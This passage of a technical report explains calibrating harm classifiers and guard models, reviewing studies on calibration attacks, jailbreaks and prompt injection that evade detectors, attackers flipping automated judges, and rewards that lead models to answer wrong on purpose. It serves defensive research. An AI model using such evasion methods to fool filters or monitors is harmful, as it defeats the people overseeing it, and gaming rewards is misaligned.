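Suppose only 80% of the messages with a raw score of 6.9 are harmful. Temperature scaling divides every raw score by the same positive number T, called the temperature. With T = 5, the raw score becomes 6.9 / 5 = 1.38, and σ(1.38) is about 0.80. A raw score of −6.9 becomes −1.38, so its probability rises from 0.001 to 0.20. Temperatures above 1 move probabilities towards 0.5, and those below 1 move them towards 0 or 1.

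To choose T, the developer finds the value that gives the lowest log loss on labelled examples not used in training. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, the average of −ln(probability given to the actual outcome). Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that at the best T, the observed loss equals the loss expected if the probabilities were correct. In the example, the expected loss for scores of 0.999 is 0.008, but the observed loss is 1.38 because a fifth of the messages are benign. For scores of 0.80, both losses are 0.50.

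The fit goes wrong if the classifier makes no mistakes on the examples, because the loss then keeps falling as T approaches zero and every score moves towards 0 or 1. A small sample can easily contain no mistakes. The classifier from the running example makes 109 errors in 10,000 messages, so a sample of 100 has a one in three chance of containing none. Mattei and Loureiro suggest requiring T to be at least 1, which prevents the correction from making the scores more extreme.

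Temperature scaling can't change a two-class ranking or a verdict made at a threshold of 0.5. The proof takes two steps:

- If z₁ > z₂ and T > 0, then z₁/T > z₂/T. Since σ always increases with its input, σ(z₁/T) > σ(z₂/T). Every pair of messages keeps its order, so the AUROC is unchanged.
- A harm score is above 0.5 exactly when its raw score is above 0. Dividing by a positive number never changes the sign of z, so each score stays on its side of 0.5.

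The second step doesn't cover other thresholds. An analyst who opens every message above 4.8% would skip one with a raw score of −6.9 before the correction but open it afterwards, even though the verdict is "benign" both times.

With three or more classes, temperature scaling still leaves the verdicts unchanged, but it can change the order of the confidence scores. Suppose a guard model gives one message probabilities of 0.51 for fraud, 0.49 for spam and 0 for safe, and gives another message 0.63, 0.185 and 0.185 for the same classes. At T = 2, the first message's confidence drops only from 0.51 to 0.505, while the second's drops from 0.63 to 0.48, which puts it below the first.

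### Platt scaling

Platt scaling is older and slightly more flexible. John Platt introduced it in 1999 for support vector machines, classifiers whose raw scores aren't log-odds. It fits two numbers, a and b:

corrected score = σ(a × z + b).

Temperature scaling is the case where a = 1/T and b = 0. Changing b shifts all the raw scores by the same amount, which is the correction needed when the base rate changes. Going from a base rate of 50% to 1% means setting a = 1 and b = ln(1/99), or about −4.6. A message with a harm score of 0.9 then drops to about 0.08, as in the earlier odds calculation. The ranking of messages stays the same if a is positive, but this message's label changes from "harmful" to "benign". Temperature scaling can't make this correction, so it is a poor choice for a classifier whose training data contained a much higher proportion of harmful messages than real traffic does.

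*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) made temperature scaling popular by showing that fitting a single number could greatly reduce the ECE. For a 110-layer network that sorted small pictures into 100 classes, temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 0.165 to 0.013. A more general version of Platt scaling, which fitted about 10,000 numbers for the same task, overfitted and raised the ECE to 0.255.

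Correction can also damage scores that were already good. A news classifier in the same study had an ECE of 0.0085 before temperature scaling and 0.0091 after, a negligible difference. Cavus (2026), in *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?*, found larger effects on nine sets of credit data, especially with flexible methods and small samples. Because corrections differ in how they change individual scores, Cavus warns that an insider could choose one to get a particular applicant accepted or rejected while the overall figures still looked fine.

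### Contextual calibration

Contextual calibration needs no labelled examples. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 a prompt with one negative and one positive film review, followed by "N/A" in place of the next review. An unbiased model would presumably have given "Positive" a probability of 50%, but GPT-3 gave it 61.8%. Some of this bias comes from the prompt, because GPT-3 favoured labels that appeared often in the prompt or near its end.

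The correction divides each label's probability by its probability on the empty input. If a real review gets 0.60 for "Positive" and 0.40 for "Negative", the results are 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05, so the verdict changes to "Negative". This is the same as subtracting ln(0.618/0.382), or 0.48, from the raw score. It is therefore Platt scaling with a = 1 and b = −0.48, except that b comes from the empty input instead of labelled data. The method raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

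Despite its name, contextual calibration doesn't produce calibrated probabilities, and Zhao and colleagues say they have a different aim. The method assumes that an empty input should score 50%, which makes little sense for a filter when 1% of messages are harmful. An empty input may not be neutral either. *Batch Calibration* (2023) gives the example of a task that asks whether a sentence answers a question. When both are "N/A", models lean towards "yes", possibly because the two texts match.

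### Rewarding accurate confidence

Developers often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many questions and training makes the kinds of output that get a high reward more likely. The reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then gets 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" gets 0, so the model learns to guess. Its stated confidence does not affect the reward.

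Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a penalty for inaccurate confidence. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, then

reward = y − (q − y)².

Let p be the true chance that the answer is right. The expected penalty is the expected Brier score, p(1 − p) + (q − p)², so

expected reward = p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)².

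For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating a confidence of 0.6 gives an expected score of 0.36, while stating 1.0 gives 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20. The expected score is always highest when the stated confidence q equals the probability p that the answer is right. That highest score is p², which increases with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. A guess with a 10% chance of being right still has an expected score of 0.01 if the model states 0.1, but −0.80 if it states 1.0.

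Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA, a set of questions about short texts. They first removed some of the relevant paragraphs, so that some questions lacked the information needed to answer them. They then tested the model on new questions of the same kind and on six datasets not used in training, which included maths, science and trivia questions.

| | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: Brier | Unfamiliar: accuracy | Unfamiliar: ECE | Unfamiliar: Brier |
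|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| The same, with a separate model to score confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

With the correctness reward, both error figures equal the share of wrong answers, as they would if the model always claimed near certainty. The calibration reward removed almost all of the ECE on familiar questions and barely reduced accuracy. But always stating 62% confidence would have given a Brier score of 0.235, so the model's score of 0.21 is only a modest improvement in telling right answers from wrong ones. On unfamiliar questions, confidence was still off by 0.21 on average, even though nobody had designed those questions to mislead the model.

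The prompt also asked the model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a number. Asking the correctness-trained model for the same analysis reduced its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

### Rewards that make wrong answers pay

Small changes to the reward can ruin the model. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares several versions. If the penalty is doubled, the expected reward for honest confidence is p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below 0.5. The model then does better by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of 0, which gets a reward of zero. The table shows the results for a small Qwen model on a similar version of HotpotQA.

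| Reward | Expected reward if confidence is honest | A deliberately wrong answer earns more when | Accuracy, easy questions | Accuracy, hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | p | Never | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Correctness − squared error | p² | Never | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Correctness − 2 × squared error | p(2p − 1) | p is below 0.5 | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Correctness − log loss | p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) | p is below 0.65 | 20.2% | 2.0% |
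| Squared error alone, as a penalty | −p(1 − p) | p is below 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Accuracy fell most, in relative terms, on the hard questions, where a genuine attempt was most likely to be penalised. Some models ended up answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The damage also varied between datasets. With the doubled penalty, accuracy on easy problems was 95% in one maths dataset and zero in another, so a successful trial on one dataset doesn't show that a reward is safe.

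Rewards that favour honest confidence can differ in how much they penalise overstating and understating it. One gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 0.8 lowers the expected reward by 0.077 compared with stating 0.6, while stating 0.4 lowers it by only 0.038. Under Damani's reward, both lower it by 0.04. Tan and colleagues found that rewards which penalise overstatement more tended to produce less confident models. That might suit a filter whose worst failure is confidently labelling an attack safe, but the first reward also cut accuracy on easy problems in one maths dataset from 53% to 33%.

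For a classifier with two labels, the developer can use a simpler method and train the harm score directly on a proper scoring rule. This works because "unsafe" at a confidence of 0.8 and "safe" at 0.2 imply the same harm score and have the same squared error. In *Narrow Decision Models*, a design for small models that make an organisation's routine decisions, Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) recommend this method when the right labels are known. They point out that it has the same optimum as reinforcement learning with a calibration reward, without the random variation from sampling answers. Calibration rewards are more useful for models that reason before answering, because nobody has labels for the reasoning.

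### Habits that survive training

Reinforcement learning can reward only the confidence values that a model states. Before training, the models that Wang and colleagues studied rarely stated values below 0.5, so training had few low values to reward. If a model states 0.3 once in 1,000 answers and training samples eight answers per question, 0.3 comes up about once in 125 questions. Wang and colleagues prove that the push towards or away from a value is proportional to how often the model states it.

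When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with Damani's reward, its ECE fell during training but its AUROC did not improve. Its confidence scores mostly moved between a few values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of maths problems than on an easier set, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

CalibSFT teaches the model to use the whole confidence scale before reinforcement learning begins. The model answers each training question 50 times. The target confidence for each answer is the average of the share of the 50 that were right and that answer's own score, which is 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. If 30 of the 50 are right, the share is 0.6, so right answers get a target of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3. The 50 targets still average 0.6. Many questions are so easy or so hard that the model gets them right or wrong all 50 times, which makes 61% of the targets exactly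 0 or 1, so the developer selects equal numbers of examples for each target value. The model then learns confidence from all the selected answers but reasoning only from the right ones, to avoid copying mistakes.

| | Maths: ECE | Maths: AUROC | Other subjects: ECE | Other subjects: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any of this training | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| CalibSFT alone | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
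| Calibration reward alone | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then calibration reward | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

The training problems were all maths. CalibSFT also improved the results of four other confidence-training methods. Used alone, it cut the ECE in other subjects by almost half but made the ranking worse. Even the best combination had twice the calibration error on other subjects as on maths.

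### What the repairs assume about future messages

Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that the examples used for fitting and the later data come from the same distribution. For a filter, the essential part of this assumption is that messages with a given raw score remain harmful at the same rate. Contextual calibration relies on the model having the same bias on real messages as on an empty input. Training with calibration rewards relies on whatever made the model unsure on its training questions also being present when it is wrong later. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier findings that calibration gets worse when the data change, even if accuracy partly holds up.

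Developers can't learn from ordinary traffic how often a new attack will get a low score. A fixed formula also gives the same output for any two messages with the same raw score. For example, in *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested Prompt-Guard-2 on scams and misinformation inserted into documents. Prompt-Guard-2 is a detector from Meta for prompt injection, which is instructions hidden in text to divert a language model from its task. The attacks it missed had an average harm score of 0.002. A temperature of 5 would raise a score of 0.002 to 0.22, but it would do the same to every harmless document at 0.002. A developer fitting the temperature on ordinary documents would never choose 5, because the low scores are right for those documents.

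A developer cannot reliably correct a classifier's scores for new traffic just by collecting unlabelled messages from it. Suppose a quarter of the messages with a certain score are harmful in one possible future and three quarters in another, and the texts look the same in both. Any corrected score will be off by at least 0.25 in one of them. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove more generally that no method that uses old labels and new unlabelled data can guarantee calibration unless there is some restriction on how the labels can change.

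Harmless traffic can be used to guarantee a limit on false alarms. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) describes a rule that, like conformal prediction, sets the threshold by rank, so that the chance of flagging a new harmless message is at most a chosen level, such as 1%. The guarantee holds whatever attackers do, as long as harmless messages stay the same, but it doesn't limit the share of attacks missed.

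### Refitting on attacks

An organisation can get labelled attacks from a red team, a group it asks to attack its own system. A few labels from the right source can be more useful than many from the wrong one. Afrin and Shihab studied language models that judged answers in eight kinds of task, such as maths, coding and summarizing. A temperature fitted to 16 labelled answers from the new task did harm in 9% of cases, compared with 34% for Platt scaling fitted on a different task. The result supports fitting on the right kind of data, but the study didn't test this against an attacker.

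Refitting helps most when an attack has shifted the scores but left the ranking intact. Biswas also used a Qwen model as a detector, with a threshold chosen on ordinary prompts. It missed 80.5% of hidden instructions that hijacked a model's output, for instance by making the model reply in code. But its AUROC on these attacks was 0.909, and it flagged only 0.1% of harmless documents, so a lower threshold would have caught many more attacks. Another detector, ProtectAI-v2, had an AUROC of 0.42 on the same attacks, which is worse than random. No correction that preserves the ranking could fix this, so its developer would have to retrain it or add other information.

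The share of attacks in the fitting data also affects the corrected confidence. Suppose verdicts with a stated confidence of 0.999 are right 99.9% of the time on ordinary messages and 80% of the time on red-team messages. If the developer fits a temperature on equal numbers of each, the corrected confidence is about 0.90, which is too low for ordinary messages and too high for attacks. If attacks make up 1% of real traffic, 99.7% of these verdicts are right. The developer should weight the examples to match the expected traffic, but an attacker can change that mix at any time.

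A more serious limit is that the next attack may differ from the red team's. The same Prompt-Guard-2 model missed 1% of jailbreaks (prompts written to make a model ignore its rules), 22% of the inserted scams and misinformation, and 69% of the hijacking instructions. A red team that tried only jailbreaks would have found almost nothing to correct. Attackers also have reason to switch methods if they notice that a correction has made one less effective.

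Organisations may be slow to find out because, as Leong (2026) observes in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, true labels rarely arrive in real time. Leong tested an alarm that compares the latest 100 scores with an earlier set. It detected 86.8% of changes, after about 40 messages on average, but the changed streams consisted mostly of harmful prompts. An attack that makes up 1% of traffic and receives scores like those of harmless messages would hardly alter the distribution of scores.

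A developer can estimate part of this risk before release by leaving one type of attack out of the fitting data, checking the corrected scores on that type, and repeating this for each of the others. The results show how well a correction carries over between attacks the red team already knows. They may overstate how well the correction works against an attack that someone designs after studying the corrected classifier.

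## Experiments on confidence scores under attack

Most attacks on classifiers try to change the verdict, but an attack on confidence can leave every verdict alone, so accuracy tests miss it.

Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 messages and gets 950 right. Its confidence is 0.97 in the right verdicts and 0.6 in the 50 wrong ones, so an analyst who checks every verdict below 0.7 finds all the errors. An attacker could change these scores without changing any verdict, so accuracy would stay at 95%. If the attacker raises the confidence in the wrong verdicts to 0.97, the analyst finds none of the errors. If the attacker instead lowers the confidence in the right verdicts to 0.6, the analyst has 1,000 verdicts to check and will probably run out of time. Random scores would give the analyst no reason to check one verdict before another.

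### Calibration attacks on image classifiers

In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) tested attacks that make small changes to an input. The attacks had four aims, which were to lower confidence, to raise it, to make it random, and to miscalibrate the classifier as badly as possible by lowering confidence in correct labels and raising it in wrong ones. They attacked two standard kinds of image network, ResNet-50 and a Vision Transformer (ViT). The table gives results for CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. The attacks left every predicted label unchanged, so accuracy stayed at 88.1% for ResNet-50 and 93.5% for ViT.

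| Aim of the attack | ResNet-50: mean confidence | ResNet-50: ECE | ViT: mean confidence | ViT: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.916 | 0.052 | 0.882 | 0.064 |
| Lower confidence | 0.465 | 0.540 | 0.404 | 0.572 |
| Raise confidence | 0.996 | 0.124 | 0.974 | 0.043 |
| Random confidence | 0.514 | 0.558 | 0.471 | 0.549 |
| Worst miscalibration | 0.502 | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.616 |

Raising ViT's confidence improved its ECE because the model had been underconfident, and higher scores brought its average confidence closer to its accuracy. But the attack also raised confidence in wrong labels, so a team that monitored only ECE would have mistaken the attack for an improvement.

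ECE has a maximum, which depends on the number of classes K. In the worst case, every wrong label has a confidence of 1, and every right label has the lowest confidence that a winning label can have, 1/K. With accuracy q,

maximum ECE = (1 − q) × 1 + q × (1 − 1/K) = 1 − q/K.

For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 the limit is 0.99, so the attacks stopped well short of it. A harmful-or-benign classifier has a lower limit, because confidence in its verdict can't fall below 0.5. The classifier from the running example is right 98.9% of the time, so its ECE can't exceed about 0.51.

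The attacks took few queries. An attacker who could see only the classifier's outputs needed an average of 73 per picture to produce the worst miscalibration of ResNet-50. Larger networks took more queries but ended up about as badly miscalibrated. Lowering confidence was easier than raising it. For pictures that ResNet-50 had labelled with about 90% confidence, lowering the score by ten percentage points took 8.5 queries on average, and raising it by up to ten points took 36.5. If the same is true of filters, an attacker would find it easier to flood an analyst with low-confidence verdicts than to hide wrong ones by raising their confidence.

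Existing detectors of altered images often missed these attacks. On CIFAR-100, three detectors had AUROCs of 0.90 to 1.00 against an ordinary attack that changes labels, but only 0.52 to 0.78 against its counterpart that raises confidence. The attacks also hardly changed heat maps of the parts of an image that the network relied on.

Obadinma and colleagues also compared defences against the worst-miscalibration attack. The table gives ResNet-50's ECE under attack on CIFAR-100, Caltech-101 (photographs of objects) and German traffic signs.

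| Defence | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-101 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.606 | 0.397 | 0.419 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.643 | 0.347 | 0.396 |
| Adversarial training | 0.431 | 0.079 | 0.160 |
| Adversarial Attack Against Attackers | 0.225 | 0.100 | 0.071 |
| Compression scaling | 0.218 | 0.065 | 0.097 |

Temperature scaling made little difference. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked pictures, helped more but reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 79%. The two most effective defences adjust the network's scores after training. Adversarial Attack Against Attackers does this to mislead anyone searching for an attack by querying the network. Compression scaling, designed by Obadinma and colleagues, moves low scores up into a narrow, high range, on the assumption that a good classifier is usually right.

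Compression scaling may help analysts less than these figures suggest. Squeezing all the scores towards a high value can lower the ECE without helping anyone find the errors. Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time, with a confidence of 0.85 when right and 0.99 when wrong. Its ECE is only about 0.23, but an analyst who checked the least certain labels first would have to go through every correct label before reaching an error.

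### Attacks on stated confidence

*On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* tests attacks meant to lower the confidence language models state while roughly preserving the question's meaning. Most experiments used Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo, with further checks on Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o. The questions covered medicine, common misconceptions, and facts that take several steps to work out. In the worst case, average confidence fell by 30%.

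The size of the fall depended on how the model gave its confidence. The table shows the effect of one attack on the questions about misconceptions.

| How the model gave its confidence | Llama-3-8B: mean confidence | Llama-3-8B: questions with lower confidence | GPT-3.5: mean confidence | GPT-3.5: questions with lower confidence | GPT-3.5: right answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly with the answer | 87.1% → 83.1% | 19% | 94.1% → 93.4% | 9% | 22% |
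| After reasoning | 86.7% → 82.6% | 22% | 92.2% → 90.1% | 22% | 19% |
| For each step, then overall | 61.0% → 49.8% | 52% | 68.8% → 58.7% | 59% | 28% |
| Averaged over several answers | 87.8% → 77.0% | 67% | 93.2% → 89.7% | 54% | 22% |

The attack changed about a fifth of GPT-3.5's right answers, but the model's average direct confidence hardly moved, staying above 93%. This stability is not a sign of robustness, because a score that stays high whatever the model answers is of little use to an analyst.

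Most of the mitigations tested in the paper were ineffective or made matters worse. Based on the table, one reason may be that averaging several answers to steady the score gave the attacker more chances to lower it, since a drop in any one answer's confidence lowers the average. Defences that reword or clean up the input may have a different problem, because small changes in wording can shift stated confidence even without an attack.

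These results provide little evidence about the most dangerous case for a filter, in which an attacker raises the model's confidence that a harmful message is safe, because the attacks were designed only to lower confidence and the tasks were question answering. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so the shifts may be larger or smaller in current models.

### An audit of nine guard models

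Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine open guard models, which developers had trained specifically to detect harm, on 12 benchmarks. Six of the models can label both users' prompts and an AI system's responses, and the other three label only responses. Seven benchmarks contain prompts, four contain responses, and one contains jailbreak prompts together with the responses they produced.

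Liu and colleagues calculate confidence from the token probabilities of the two labels, rescaled to add up to 1. Their ECE therefore applies to confidence in the verdict, not to the harm score. The table's first two columns of figures are averages over the ordinary benchmarks.

| Guard model | ECE, prompts | ECE, responses | ECE, jailbreak prompts | ECE, responses to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
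| Llama-Guard | 28.5% | 22.7% | 69.3% | 30.8% |
| Llama-Guard2 | 22.9% | 23.2% | 59.6% | 24.4% |
| Llama-Guard3 | 16.1% | 24.0% | 46.2% | 20.8% |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 22.7% | 26.1% | 40.4% | 21.5% |
| Aegis-Guard-Permissive | 22.0% | 19.4% | 54.4% | 12.1% |
| HarmBench-Llama | – | 28.0% | – | 27.1% |
| HarmBench-Mistral | – | 17.8% | – | 19.8% |
| MD-Judge | – | 11.4% | – | 12.9% |
| WildGuard | 14.4% | 18.8% | 34.9% | 13.1% |

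Liu and colleagues treat an ECE above 10% as poor, and even the best model in each task averaged more than that. ECE also varied widely between benchmarks, with WildGuard's ranging from 4.4% to 33.8% on prompts. Many of the models, including WildGuard and the Llama-Guard family, gave most of their verdicts a confidence above 90%, whether they were right or wrong.

The Llama-Guard models' errors were mostly misses. On prompts from the mixed benchmark WildGuardMix, Llama-Guard3 flagged 4.4% of the safe prompts and missed 34.9% of the harmful ones. Harmful prompts made up 44% of that benchmark, but if they made up 1% of real traffic and the two rates stayed the same, only 4.7% of the verdicts would be wrong. A model that was always nearly certain would then have an ECE of about 5%, which looks good, even though it would confidently pass about a third of the harmful prompts.

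Jailbreaks raised the average ECE on prompts from 21% to 51% but left it at about 20% on responses. Liu and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks alter prompts more than they alter the resulting responses. This is a reason to screen a system's responses as well as its prompts.

Part of the increase on prompts may come from the mix of cases, since the jailbreak benchmark is built from harmful requests. HarmBench's ordinary prompts are a fairer comparison because they are all harmful too. WildGuard's ECE was 6.3% on those prompts and 34.9% on the jailbreaks, and Llama-Guard3's was 8.8% and 46.2%. But the original Llama-Guard's ECE was already 68.1% on the ordinary prompts, so jailbreaks had little room to increase it.

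### How a high F1 and a high ECE can both hold

WildGuard's 34.9% is surprising because its F1 score on the same jailbreak prompts was 92.8%, the best of any model. F1 combines precision and the detection rate into one number:

F1 = 2 × harmful items flagged / (2 × harmful items flagged + false alarms + misses).

F1 depends only on the labels, not on confidence, so a high F1 doesn't rule out bad calibration, but it does limit how much of the ECE can come from overconfidence. With an F1 of 92.8%, at most 13.4% of the verdicts can be wrong. Even if the model were completely certain of every wrong verdict, those verdicts could add only 13.4 percentage points to the ECE. The other 21.5 points must come from correct verdicts with too little confidence. Unless the F1 and ECE were computed from different readings of the model's output, WildGuard's average confidence in its correct verdicts was no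 more than about 75%.

Here is one set of 1,000 jailbreak prompts that would produce both figures.

| | Prompts | Confidence | Share right | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 866 | 0.75 | 100% | 0.866 × 0.25 = 0.217 |
| Missed | 134 | 0.99 | 0% | 0.134 × 0.99 = 0.133 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 86.6% | 0.349 |

The 0.99 confidence in the misses is an assumption, because the paper does not report the distribution of WildGuard's confidence on these prompts. If it were true, an analyst who checked the least certain verdicts would keep confirming correct flags and never reach the misses.

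The audit contains other signs of correct verdicts given with low confidence. Llama-Guard2 missed 11.3% of HarmBench's ordinary harmful prompts, but its ECE on them was 30.3%, far more than the misses alone could produce. Guard models' confidence on harmful prompts can therefore be too low as well as too high.

### Which corrections helped the guard models

Liu and colleagues tried three corrections that don't require retraining the guard model. They fitted temperature scaling on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, and used the same temperature on all the other benchmarks. Contextual calibration measures each model's bias on a blank input, while batch calibration estimates it from the model's average output on a batch of unlabelled items. The table averages the ECE over the models that can do each task.

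| Correction | Prompts | Responses | Jailbreak prompts | Responses to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.1% | 21.3% | 50.8% | 20.3% |
| Temperature scaling | 20.5% | 19.8% | 49.1% | 18.1% |
| Contextual calibration | 21.5% | 26.4% | 43.9% | 24.6% |
| Batch calibration | 25.7% | 21.4% | 54.2% | 17.9% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that contextual calibration is the better choice for prompts and temperature scaling for responses. Contextual calibration helped five of the six models on ordinary prompts, but it raised WildGuard's ECE from 14.4% to 24.1%, which cancelled the other models' gains on average. Temperature scaling gave eight of the nine models small gains on ordinary responses, but it made MD-Judge, the best calibrated of the nine, slightly worse.

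The success of contextual calibration on jailbreak prompts is probably misleading. Most of the models lean towards "safe" on a blank input, so the correction pushes every score towards "unsafe", which is bound to look good on a benchmark of harmful prompts. Aegis-Guard-Defensive leans towards "unsafe", and contextual calibration raised its ECE on jailbreak prompts from 40.4% to 54.5%.

The same push would make harm scores too high on ordinary traffic, as WildGuard's results show. WildGuard gives a blank input a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the correction multiplies the odds of harm by 0.995/0.005, or 199. Its ECE fell to 0.2% or less on the two benchmarks with only harmful prompts, but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation benchmark, where about two thirds of the prompts are safe. In the running example, the correction would raise an ordinary message's harm score from 0.1%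 to about 17%. The analyst, who opens everything above 4.8%, would have to read almost all the mail.

If every prompt in a batch is harmful, batch calibration treats the high average score as bias and wrongly lowers the scores. On HarmBench's ordinary prompts, this raised WildGuard's ECE from 6.3% to 30.6%. An attacker who floods a filter with harmful messages could cause the same error.

Liu and colleagues also fitted the temperature for the three Llama-Guard models on 100 examples from WildGuardMix's training set. This lowered Llama-Guard's ECE on the benchmark's test prompts from 28.6% to 19.9%, while the temperature from XSTest lowered it to 26.0%. The other two models improved similarly, but all three still had an ECE above 16% on prompts.

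Some of the errors come from what the models learned to do, and rescaling the scores cannot fix them. When Liu and colleagues had Llama-Guard3 classify a blank response, its average probability of "safe" was 63% after a safe prompt and 16% after a harmful one. A blank response is harmless in both cases, so the model was partly classifying the prompt. Such a model may flag a refusal because the request was harmful.

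The guard models' calibration also depended on which system wrote the responses. Llama-Guard2's ECE was 5.8% on Qwen's responses and 39.4% on Zephyr's, although each group had fewer than 70 responses. It was zero on responses from GPT-4, which mostly refused outright. A low ECE on a well-defended system's responses may therefore mean only that refusals are easy to recognise.

All nine guard models have between 7 and 13 billion parameters and date from 2024 or earlier. The audit provides no direct evidence about larger or newer models, or about commercial services that don't reveal token probabilities.

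### Automated judges of harmful responses

Researchers who test attacks on a language model need to know which of its responses are harmful. They usually rely on an automated judge, either a classifier trained for the task or a general language model prompted to grade responses. If a developer uses a judge's labels to check or correct confidence scores, the judge's errors will distort the result.

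In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) compared four judges with human labels on 596 responses. Three people labelled each response, and the majority label counted as correct. By that standard, 270 responses (45%) were harmful. Recall is the detection rate, and the last column is calculated from the precision and recall.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Responses it labels harmful |
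|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench-Llama (trained classifier) | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini (general model) | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (general model) | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B (general model) | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

A researcher could therefore report an attack success rate anywhere from 3% to 53% for the same responses. Gao recommends multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision, which removes false alarms. For HarmBench-Llama, this gives 44%, close to the human figure. It does nothing about misses, so Qwen2.5-7B's 8% stays at about 8%. The full correction is

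true rate = reported rate × precision / recall,

which works only if precision and recall are the same on the new responses as on the labelled ones.

The effect on calibration figures can be just as large. Suppose a guard model gives 100 responses a harm score of 0.45 and 45 of them are harmful, so the score is perfectly calibrated. If the judges perform on these responses as they did in Gao's test, HarmBench-Llama's labels would make the score look about 0.08 too low, and Qwen2.5-7B's would make it look about 0.37 too high.

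Gao also found that attackers can flip judges' verdicts without removing the harm from a response.

The general models in this test were small, and Gao did not tune their prompts, so larger models or better prompts might miss much less harm. HarmBench-Llama had an advantage because the 596 responses come from a set made to validate HarmBench's classifiers. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* treats recall as the critical measure for safety, since a missed harm is usually worse than a false alarm. That is sensible for a filter, but someone measuring how often attacks succeed needs to avoid both errors.

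### Judges under changed conditions

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests automated judges on responses produced by five attacks on four open models, with 6,642 human labels. StrongREJECT, another automated judge, had labeled all the responses harmful, but people rated 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses from each combination of attack and model, four other judges did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

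Accuracy varied with both the attack and the model that wrote the response. When harmful requests were undisguised, HarmBench-Llama correctly judged 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses and 58% of Gemma-27B's. Changing the threshold would not have helped much. JailJudge, another of the four, had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.64 on Llama-3.1-8B's responses, depending on the attack, so its scores barely separated harmful responses from harmless ones.

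HarmBench-Llama was right 90% of the time in Gao's test, and how researchers chose the responses probably explains much of the difference from the results in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. That paper covers only responses that StrongREJECT had already classified as harmful, which leaves out most of the obvious refusals. Suppose 900 of 1,000 responses are clear refusals that a judge always labels correctly, and it gets 55 of the remaining 100 right. Its overall accuracy is 95.5%, but its accuracy on the difficult responses is only 55%, close to the coin flip in the paper's title.

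Harmless responses that a judge wrongly flags have a large effect on published results, because evaluators often count an attack as successful if the judge flags any of its attempts. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses. If the errors are independent, an attack that makes 100 attempts, all producing harmless responses, still has a 63% chance of counting as a success. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest once the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision.

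Adding more judges didn't solve the problem. On some kinds of request, the four judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong. When three of them were wrong about a response, the fourth usually was too, and at least three of the judges had an accuracy of 30% or lower in those cases. Agreement between judges is therefore weak evidence that a label is right, as is agreement between repeated answers from one model.

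Developers need some human labels to check confidence scores under attack, and these should cover responses that the judge called harmless. *A Coin Flip for Safety* has no human labels for such responses because labelling so many refusals would have used up the budget. It therefore can't show how much harm StrongREJECT missed. With labels for a random sample from each side of the judge's threshold, a developer could estimate how often the judge misses harmful responses and how often it flags harmless ones.

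## Simulations of triage with a limited number of reviewers

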